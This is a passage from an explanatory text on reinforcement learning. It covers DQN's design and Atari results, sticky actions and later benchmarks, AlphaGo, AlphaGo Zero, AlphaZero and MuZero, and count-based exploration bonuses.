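This is clearly right for some tasks. Twelve numbers are enough to solve the four-room building, and a robot that stored a trillion would deliver no faster. An agent needs to represent only the differences in the world that affect its reward, and Dong and colleagues show that it can do well with few agent states if they capture those differences. Amii's summary also restricts the hypothesis to "many problems". A robot that works in a closed warehouse may well have more than enough capacity to represent everything that affects its reward.

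Growth helps an agent less when it shares the world with other agents. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the world is obviously more complex than any agent in it, because it contains many other agents. If ten equally large robots share a building, each faces nine others, and doubling the size of all ten leaves that proportion the same. The argument is strongest in markets, traffic and games, where success depends on predicting what others will do. It is much weaker for a robot when the agents around it all follow a simple timetable.

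Another way to outgrow the world would be to generate more experience artificially. The interviewer objects that people can simulate endlessly many worlds, and that some self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation with good results. Javed replies that engineers had to build those simulators and fix them whenever they were wrong, and Sutton adds that something unexpected will still happen on the road. Both have a stake in the answer because they founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn continually. Their reply does not show that simulation fails, and Javed agrees that agents should learn from simulators, preferably ones the agents build and correct from their own experience.

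A larger network can also store a longer and more detailed past, which lets an agent distinguish more of the situations it would confuse with a smaller network. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent can in principle overcome every form of partial observability by compressing its past into a summary that approximates the true state. In the unbounded world of Lewandowski and colleagues, however, no finite summary is complete. How much reward the agent loses as a result depends on the distortion, which neither theory estimates for a real building or street.

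A larger network also cannot store data that do not exist yet. Even if it stored every building now standing, it would have no record of a lift designed next year. The robot might still be able to use that lift if the lift resembles older ones in the features the network has learned. Otherwise the robot has to learn how the lift works when it gets there, and a larger network helps only if the network can still learn.

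## Atari: learning to act from pixels and score

No theorem guarantees that Q-learning works with a deep network, so researchers had to test it by experiment. They used the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with more than 500 simple games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) had introduced software, built around an emulator of the console, that presents every game in the same form. The agent receives the screen, picks one of 18 joystick actions and gets the change in the score as its reward. The paper's own learning agents relied on hand-designed features, such as a record of which of the console's 128 colours appeared in each of 224 tiles of the screen.

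*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the designed features with a network that learns its own, called a deep Q-network (DQN), and trained it on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested a larger version on 49 games.

### From the screen to a value for each action

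The emulator produces 60 frames a second. DQN receives every fourth frame and chooses an action, which the emulator repeats until the next choice, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second.

The console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show an object only on every other frame. DQN removes this flicker by keeping, for each pixel, the higher value from the current frame and the one before. It then drops the colour and shrinks the picture from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84. It stacks the four most recent pictures because a single screen of Pong, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

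The 2013 version did not yet combine neighbouring frames, which caused a problem in Space Invaders. The agent looked at every fourth frame, and the blinking lasers were visible only in the frames it skipped. Mnih and colleagues had it look at every third frame in that game instead. The lasers' effects would have looked random to the earlier agent, just as a lift's effects would to the robot with no concept of a lift.

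The stack of pictures passes through three convolutional layers. The first has 32 filters, each a grid of weights covering an 8-by-8-pixel patch of all four pictures. The network slides each filter across the image in steps of four pixels, computes a weighted sum at every position and replaces negative results with zero. Since a filter uses the same weights everywhere, one that responds to a ball in the left corner also responds to a ball in the right corner. The second layer applies 64 filters to the output of the first, and the third applies another 64 to the output of the second. The next layer has 512 units, each of which combines all the outputs of the third layer. The final layer has one output for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game uses. Each output is the estimated value of one action, so a single pass through the network is enough to compare them all.

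This adds up to about 1.7 million weights.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. To discover better actions, it must sometimes try others, and DQN simply picks these at random. At first, all its actions are random. The share of random actions falls steadily to 10% over the first million frames and then stays there.

### One step of learning

DQN learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target:

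loss = [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Here θ stands for the network's current weights, and θ⁻ for an older copy of them. The expression in brackets is the same correction that Q-learning applies to a table, except that it uses these two sets of weights.

Suppose the agent is playing Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. It moves its paddle left, and a brick disappears. The reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 10. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network estimated 10.2 for moving left, the error is 0.7 and the loss is 0.49. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the estimate. If the move had ended the game, there would be no next screen, so the target would be just the reward, 1, and the error would be −9.2. DQN limits the error to between −1 and 1 so that a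 single large error cannot change the weights too much.

The agent stores its moves in a replay memory, which holds the latest million frames, and each update uses 32 moves drawn from it at random. Successive screens are nearly identical, so learning from moves in order would mean making nearly the same update many times. It could also create a feedback loop. If the agent currently prefers to go left, its new experience comes mostly from the left side of the screen, and the network adapts to that side at the expense of the right. Replay mixes in older experience and lets the agent learn from the same move more than once.

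DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the weights, called the target network, which it refreshes only after a set number of updates. Without this copy, an update that raised the value of one screen would tend to raise the value of the next screen too, because the two look alike, so the target would move away as the estimate approached it.

In the two-room corridor, learning only from the move between the rooms made the weight w grow without limit. If a frozen copy supplied the target, w would climb from 1 to 1.8 and stop, then climb to 3.24 after the next refresh, and so on. The target network slows the growth but does not prevent it. A replay memory that holds both of the robot's moves in equal numbers does prevent it here, because the second move lowers w by more than the first raises it. Neither a target network nor a replay memory is guaranteed to work in a deep network.

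Mnih and colleagues tested what each part of DQN contributed by removing it. They trained agents with and without replay and a separate target network, in all four combinations and at three learning rates. On five games, they also replaced the convolutional layers with a single linear layer. Removing any of these parts hurt performance, and they describe DQN's success as critically dependent on replay. The target network may matter less, since the 2013 version had replay but no separate target network, and none of its runs diverged. The comparisons lasted only 10 million frames, a fifth of the main runs, so they don't show whether the weaker agents would have learned with more training.

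### Results on 49 games

Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning procedure and settings for every game, but trained a separate network from random weights on each one. They chose the settings by trying values on five of the games, then kept them fixed for the rest.

The agent trained on 50 million frames. It saw only every fourth frame of the game, so its training covered 200 million game frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional games tester it was compared with had about two hours of practice on each game.

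To compare games with different scoring, they used the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In the 2013 results for Breakout, random play scored 1.2, an expert human 31 and DQN 168. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human is 100%, DQN's score is 560%. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, random play scored 157, the human 18,900 and DQN 1,952, which puts DQN at 10%.

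The 2015 version did better than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored above 75% of the tester's level, the threshold that Mnih and colleagues chose for "human-level". These scores are slightly inflated because the procedure evaluated the network at intervals during training and reported the best version, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Reporting only the best version also hides cases where an agent learns to play well and then gets worse.

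DQN scored close to nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer climbs through an underground maze of rooms. The explorer earns no points before reaching the first key, which takes about 70 suitable decisions in a row. Random actions almost never produce such a sequence. Until the agent happens to succeed, every reward is 0 and every estimate is about 0, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0 and there is no error to learn from. Later agents needed special exploration methods to solve the game.

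### What the network had learned

The last layer before the outputs turns each screen into 512 numbers, the network's description of that screen. Mnih and colleagues recorded these descriptions during two hours of Space Invaders and plotted them on a flat map, with similar descriptions close together.

Screens that looked alike lay close together on the map, but so did some screens that looked different and had similar values. Some of these differed in the orange bunkers that shelter the player, which matter little near the end of a level. The network gave high values both to screens full of enemies and to almost empty ones, because clearing the last enemies brings a new screenful to shoot at. Half-empty screens got lower values.

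The network groups screens by value partly because of its design. Each output is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, so training shapes those numbers to be useful for calculating values. Still, the network had to learn from training that bunkers stop mattering, which comparing pixels would not have revealed. A further test added half an hour of human play to the map. The screens from human play fell into much the same pattern as the agent's own, so the features carried over to situations that a different player had produced.

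In Breakout, the agent learned after about 600 games to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it. The ball then bounced along the top and destroyed many bricks without another hit from the paddle. The network's value estimates rose even before the ball broke through, from about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks to about 21 just before the breakthrough, and then to more than 23 after it. Q-learning can explain this rise without assuming that the agent planned ahead. The ball sometimes got behind the wall by accident, which brought a burst of reward, and repeated updates passed that value back to the moves that had led there.

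Hand-designed features could also reach such scores. Machado and colleagues tested one set, Blob-PROST, with a linear method. After 50 million frames it averaged 3,411 points in Asterix against DQN's 3,123, and 583 against 687 in Space Invaders, though DQN scored more than twice as much in Beam Rider. DQN removed the need to design features by hand, which matters more where nobody knows in advance which features will be useful.

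### What the designers had settled

DQN started with no knowledge of balls, walls or enemies, but its designers had made many decisions on its behalf.

- **Actions.** The agent chooses from a short list and never has to find out that an action exists. Breakout needs only 4 of the 18.
- **Timing.** The emulator waits for the agent. One kind of planning program that Bellemare and colleagues tested took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which then lasted a twelfth of a second in the game.
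- **Reward.** For every game, somebody wrote code that reads the score and detects the end. A delivery robot has no such counter.
- **Reward clipping.** During training DQN counts any gain as 1 and any loss as −1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scoring. The agent can't tell a small bonus from a large one.
- **Lives.** In games with several lives, the emulator reports how many are left, and DQN treated the loss of one as the end of a training game.

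The game score is convenient to use as a reward, but it can be misleading. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop without pursuing what a human would regard as the point of the game.

*CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) made it clearer how much such choices matter. It kept the same games but replaced the 18 actions with three continuous numbers, for the joystick's angle, how far it is pushed, and the button. A standard method for continuous control did far worse in this version than DQN did in the original. Farebrother and Castro think the most likely reason is that people had tuned DQN for Atari but not the other method.

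The world of an Atari game is also closed. The console's 128 bytes of working memory can hold about 10^308 different contents, far fewer than the 10^67,970 possible inputs to the network. The set of possible states is therefore fixed before learning begins, even though no one has to list them.

### Why researchers made the joystick unreliable

In the original emulator, every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions, without learning to respond to what was on the screen.

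Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the score each earned, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for something better. Each sequence has its own entry, so nothing carries over from one screen to a similar one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

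To guard against memorisation, DQN's designers started each test game with a random number of idle steps and made the agent choose 5% of its moves at random. According to Machado and colleagues, idle steps are a weak safeguard, because the game is still predictable afterwards and programs like the Brute still do well. They proposed sticky actions instead. At every step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action then has only a 0.3% chance of being carried out without a delay.

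The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, reliable joystick | Brute, sticky | DQN, reliable joystick | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores fell sharply, while DQN's barely changed. This is good evidence that DQN had learned to react to the screen. With the reliable joystick, the Brute had scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, so ranking the methods by those scores would have put the Brute first, even though it had learned less about the game.

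Sticky actions add mild aleatoric uncertainty. The chance that the previous action repeats is 25% in both training and testing, so the agent has millions of frames to adapt to it.

### The record since 2015

Agents now learn from much less play than DQN did. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 400,000 frames, or about two hours, in each of 26 games. This is as long as the human tester practised and a five-hundredth of what DQN used. EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first to beat the human reference under this limit, with a mean human-normalised score of 190% and a median of 116%. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised these to 243% and 129%.

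An agent can have a good average score across games and still do poorly on some of them. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best of the agents compared reached 1,205 points in Alien and 292 in Amidar after two hours, about 15% of the human level in each. Some results on this benchmark also come from the old, predictable emulator. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), for example, leaves sticky actions off. It also keeps DQN's stack of four grey frames and its clipped rewards.

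With more data, agents pass the human reference score on all 57 games of the larger benchmark. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), did so within 390 million frames, whereas the earlier Agent57 trained for 90 billion, or nearly 50 years of play. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports a mean human-normalised score of 10,078% for its agent after a billion frames. A few games with very high scores, such as Atlantis at 23,561%, inflate that mean. The human reference is also low, because it comes from someone with two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same agent an average of only 77% on a scale where the human world record is 100%.

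Training a strong agent now takes less computing as well. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) describe what they believe is the strongest agent that one high-end desktop computer can train within a day. They took BTR, a descendant of DQN, and added a memory called RISE that covers the last 160 observations instead of 4. The memory gets its input from a network trained to classify ordinary images, with no training on Atari games, and these features worked better than shrunken screens. The table compares the new agent with DQN and with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains inside it. All three had 200 million frames with sticky actions.

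| Game | Random | Human | DQN | BTR + RISE | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 30 | 92 | 509 | 384 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 3,432 | 12,923 | 24,079 |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 9,801 | 120,112 | 201,084 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,113 | 154 | 26,432 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 1,852 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −45 | 0 | 0 |

Agents have improved enormously in games that give points often. In the last three games, where points are rare, the desktop agent is at best slightly better than DQN, and in Private Eye it is worse.

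*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports the strongest recent result on such games. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room. It looks for features of its experience that change slowly as it plays, then trains one skill to increase each feature and another to decrease it. On ten games where agents are known to progress slowly, Wayfarer reached a median of 69% of the human level after 200 million frames. It did about as well as DreamerV3 and better than the other agents that learn one game at a time as they play it. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in Pitfall!, and Lintunen and Machado write that all of them struggle on these games.

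General-purpose models have not overtaken these specialists. *AtariBench* (2026) compared vision-language models, which take in images and text, with agents trained by reinforcement learning on one game each. The specialists came first in 14 of 16 games over 30 seconds of play.

### New screens, new games and new rooms

When the emulator sometimes repeats a Breakout agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose, the agent keeps reaching screens it has never seen, and it handles most of them well. Atari therefore provides strong evidence for the modest form of the claim, that features learned from pixels carry over to new screens of a familiar game.

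The evidence about new games concerns the learning method rather than the trained agent. Settings chosen on five games worked on dozens of others, so the designers did not have to retune the method for each game, but the agent still had to learn each one from scratch. After 38 days of Pong, DQN had learned nothing about Breakout, and its designers trained a new network on another 38 days of play. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network that beat the human reference on 23 Atari games, but it learned from records of other agents playing these same games. Machado and colleagues say that researchers should ideally test agents on entirely novel problems, but that this is impractical. With only about 60 standard games, methods can become fitted to the collection, and researchers have been refining their agents on it for more than a decade.

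Even a score of 10,000% shows only that the agent is very good at the game it practised. It doesn't show that the agent has learned what a paddle is for or could still play well with a smaller one.

Large games contain some novelty, because an agent can enter a room it has not visited before. Lintunen and Machado took a version of Wayfarer from very early in training, when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and placed it in later rooms. One of its skills still went right and down the ladders. Another went left and used ropes, as well as a pole that resembles a rope. Both avoided the deadly skulls without further learning. The researchers picked these skills to illustrate the point and call such evidence anecdotal. The later rooms were also built from much the same ladders, ropes and skulls as the first, and an agent can get far in such a maze using features it has already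 learned.

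## Go: learning and search in a world with known rules

DQN chooses each joystick action with a single pass through its network, without looking several moves ahead. Choosing moves this way is rarely good enough in Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Stones don't move, but a connected group comes off the board when it has no empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and every earlier move earns 0.

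A program that knows the rules of Go could in principle find the best move by following every line of play to the end, but there are too many lines to follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 turns per game, which makes roughly 10^360 lines. Chess programs stop after some number of moves and judge the position with a formula, but nobody had found a good enough formula for Go. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to judge positions with one neural network and used another to choose which moves to examine.

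### AlphaGo's two networks

The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 online games. It predicted 57% of the moves in games that were not in its training data, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

A copy of this network then trained by self-play, in which it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it would not become good only at beating the latest one. After each game, the learning algorithm made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. After a day and more than a million games, the copy won over 80% of its games against the network it had started from. It also won 85% against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 games before each move, although the copy did not look ahead.

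The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on the human games, it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so recognising the game was enough to predict the winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games it had not seen. DeepMind then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was almost as accurate on new positions as on familiar ones.

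### How the search chooses what to examine

AlphaGo combines the networks by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that AlphaGo has not yet evaluated. At every step on the way down, it takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

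Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that included move a in position s. It ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that included it, and ΣN is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c, which was 5 in AlphaGo's first match against a professional, sets how much the search explores.

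Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 simulations have passed through it. The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus is 50 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average result Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 61 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| B | 35% | 32 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| C | 5% | 7 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The next simulation tries C, to which the policy network assigns a low probability but which has had good results so far. If the result is −0.5, the average for C falls to 0.20 and its score to 0.48, so the search goes back to A. If the result is 0.6, the average rises to 0.34 and the search tries C again. The search therefore tries likely moves early, but keeps trying them only if the results are good. At the opponent's turns, it uses the same formula from the opponent's point of view.

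When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. A much simpler policy chooses the moves in that game, taking 2 microseconds per move compared with the policy network's 3 milliseconds. The search passes the average back to every move on the path to that position. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits may be luck.

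Silver and colleagues measured how much each part contributed, on a rating scale where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The policy network alone rated 1,517. Searching with the value network raised this to 2,177, searching with quick games to 2,416, and searching with both to 2,890. The search also worked better with the policy network trained on human moves than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

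In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of them. In March 2016, a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### Learning without human games

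DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the estimated result v. The search uses the same kind of selection formula but no longer plays quick games to the end.

AlphaGo Zero played itself, with 1,600 simulations before each move. For each position it stored the share of visits π that the search gave each move, and the final result z of the game. Training then reduced

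loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match the visit shares. In the three-move example, suppose that move C turns out best and ends with 70% of the visits, while A has 20% and B has 10%. With the network's original probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, the second term is 2.30. If the network learns to output the visit shares instead, the term falls to 0.80.

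The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it applies the network to many later positions, where the outcome is often clearer. Training transfers this improvement to the network. The next search then starts by favouring C and can use its simulations to look further ahead in the lines that follow. Every game ends and the rules determine who won, so training doesn't only reinforce the network's existing evaluations.

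After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee match. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, and its opponent ran on 48 (Google DeepMind, 2017).

The 100–0 result doesn't show how much dropping human games helped, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that using a new type of layer and merging two networks into one each added about 600 rating points. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professional moves better and was the stronger player at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within the first day of training.

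Even after training, playing strength depended heavily on search. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was slightly weaker than the full program that had beaten Fan Hui.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

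As with DQN, the same learning method works for different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### A large world is not an open-ended one

None of these programs had to recognize stones in a camera image. AlphaGo received the board as 48 grids of numbers, which marked the stones, counted the empty points beside each group and recorded whether certain capturing sequences would work. AlphaGo Zero used only 17 grids of zeros and ones, which gave the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. Both inputs are much closer to a state than to raw sensory data, though the networks still had to learn which patterns of stones matter.

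The programs also had the exact rules. The search used them to determine the legal moves, the board position after each move and the winner. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things that would need replacing before AlphaGo Zero could learn another game.

Each point on a Go board can be black, white or empty, which gives about 1.74 × 10^172 arrangements (MathWorld). *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) calculates exactly how many of these are legal, which is about 2 × 10^170. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days played 29 million training games of at most 722 moves each, so its training covered at most about 2 × 10^10 positions. After the opening, nearly every position in a serious game is new to the program. It still plays well, which is strong evidence that a network can generalise to states it has never visited.

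But all those positions are patterns of black and white stones on the same 361 points, under the same rules. The delivery robot could do well in a building with 10^170 rooms joined by ordinary doors if it had learned how rooms and doors work. The four-room building with a new lift has far fewer states, yet it requires something the robot has not learned. Whether a world is open-ended therefore depends less on its number of states than on whether it keeps producing new kinds of things. Go also fails the formal definition by Sigaud and colleagues, since a finite set of positions cannot supply infinitely many new ones.

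An agent can keep learning for a long time under fixed rules, because in self-play each generation faces stronger opponents with new ideas. AlphaGo Zero discovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. However, the opponents change only how they choose among legal moves, and never introduce new rules or new kinds of stone.

Even a small change to the rules matters, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network for games in which White receives exactly 7.5 points to compensate for moving second. Ordinary handicap rules would have changed that number, so DeepMind tested the program in handicap games under a non-standard system that kept it.

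The rules of Go are known, and the game involves no chance or hidden information. AlphaGo's uncertainty about who is winning therefore comes only from the lack of time to work out the consequences of possible moves. More search can reduce that uncertainty without any new observation, whereas the robot could not discover a lift by calculation alone.

DeepMind has since applied similar methods outside games. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes AlphaProof as AlphaGo's most direct descendant. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove formal mathematical statements. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In formal mathematics, as in Go, a computer can apply the rules exactly and check whether an attempt has succeeded, whereas a delivery robot has no such rules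 for its building.

### Moves 37 and 78

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that professional commentators first took for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, that stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing this move at 1 in 10,000. Lee said the move changed his mind about AlphaGo being merely a machine, and that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

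AlphaGo's move 37 was new to the people watching, but producing a new move is different from coping with novelty that comes from the world. The move was on the list of legal moves from the start, and AlphaGo's achievement was to find out how good it was. Hassabis also sees a limit to what move 37 shows, and writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo was ahead until Lee played move 78, which Google DeepMind also says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo responded badly and lost. Aja Huang, one of its developers, later explained that the networks had not predicted the move and did not guide the search to the right continuation. The team then corrected the weakness.

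The selection formula may explain this. If all moves look equally good, the search divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 then gets about 10 simulations out of 100,000, too few to reveal a strength that appears only many moves later. An unlikely move can get more simulations if the first few give good results, as presumably happened with move 37. If those early results are misleading, the simulations go to other moves.

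Move 78 was legal and fully visible, so AlphaGo had all the information it needed to answer it. This was only one game, and AlphaGo won the other four, but it shows that a superhuman program can misjudge a position in the game it was trained to play when its opponent departs from the moves it predicts. Researchers later trained opponents to find such weaknesses in Go programs.

### MuZero learns its own model

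AlphaZero could not play Atari from the screen, because nobody had given it rules with which to predict what follows each joystick action. MuZero, described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a model to search with. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- **Representation:** s⁰ = h(past observations) turns what the agent has observed into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
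- **Dynamics:** rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction:** pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives the move probabilities and the value for a hidden state.

To evaluate "left, then fire" in an Atari game, MuZero applies h to the last 32 screens and actions. It then applies g for "left", which might predict a reward of 0, and again for "fire", which might predict a reward of 1. f might then estimate the value of the resulting hidden state at 10. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, this sequence is worth 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.994 × 10, or about 10.9. The search compares many such sequences without acting in the real game.

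MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play, feeding the model the actions the agent took, five steps at a time. It adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the move probabilities match the search's visit shares, and the values match what happened later in the game. The hidden state does not have to describe the screen or the true state of the game, so it can leave out a decorative background that has no effect on reward.

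In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero while doing less computation per position searched. It also matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Atari, after 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of play, it reached a median human-normalised score of 2,041% across 57 games. The best earlier agent, R2D2, had reached 1,921% with almost twice as many frames. A version of MuZero that re-examined its old games with newer networks reached 731% after 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best previous agent given the same number of frames.

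MuZero combined learning from pixels, as in DQN, with search, as in AlphaGo. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the exact rules, even when the search ran for 10 seconds instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. Search helped less in Atari, where the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the model was less accurate there. Search during training was still valuable in Ms. Pac-Man, the only game where they tested this. When they replaced search with Q-learning in the same network, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

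In board games, MuZero still received an encoded board and a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the positions it simulated during search. Its dynamics function predicts a single outcome for each action, so it cannot directly represent chance events, such as wheels sometimes slipping on a floor. Schrittwieser and colleagues left such events to future work.

MuZero also learned and played each game under the same rules. It learns its model entirely from recorded experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it does not need a list of legal moves within its search because it quickly learns not to predict actions that never occurred in training. This helps while the rules stay the same. But if a lift started to block the robot's usual door, a model trained earlier would still predict that the door worked, and a longer search would only produce more plans that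 go through it. MuZero could in principle correct its model by training on the failures, whereas AlphaZero would need a programmer to rewrite its rules.

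## Experiments on exploration: acting on what the agent does not know

MuZero can plan only with what it has learned from its own experience, so an agent needs a way to collect the experience it lacks. DQN does this by choosing some of its actions at random. Researchers have since tried to direct exploration towards whatever the agent is uncertain about. Their standard test has been Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which DQN scored close to zero.

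### Why random actions are not enough

Suppose a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row among 18 joystick actions, and any mistake sends the player back to the start. A player choosing at random succeeds with probability (1/18)^20, so it needs about 1.3 × 10^25 attempts on average. Even though most attempts end at the first choice, at DQN's 15 decisions a second they would take about two million times the age of the universe.

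An agent that notices its own progress can do far better. If each correct choice leads to a screen it hasn't seen before, and it can reliably repeat the choices that led there, it has to try at most 18 actions at each of the 20 points, or 360 attempts in total.

Montezuma's Revenge is easier than this example because many different sequences reach the first key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room, one of 24 in the first level, once every few million. It also reports that some agents with no special exploration method reliably average about 2,500 points, compared with a human reference score of 4,753.

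### Counting visits

The simplest way to notice that something is new is to count. An agent with a table can record the number of times N(s, a) it has taken each action in each state, and learn from a reward with a bonus:

r + β / √N(s, a)

The constant β sets how much weight the agent gives to novelty. The likely error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are poorest. The bonus applies what Badings and colleagues call optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the most favourable model still possible were true.

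Q-learning passes the bonus back to earlier moves, as it does any reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 at the end of a 20-step route is worth 0.41 at the start. The agent can therefore head for a distant unexplored room on purpose.

With pixels, nearly every screen has a count of zero, so plain counts would make all screens look equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a simple model that assigns a probability to any screen, based on the screens the agent has seen so far. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ is the probability the model gives the same screen straight afterwards, the pseudo-count is

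N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

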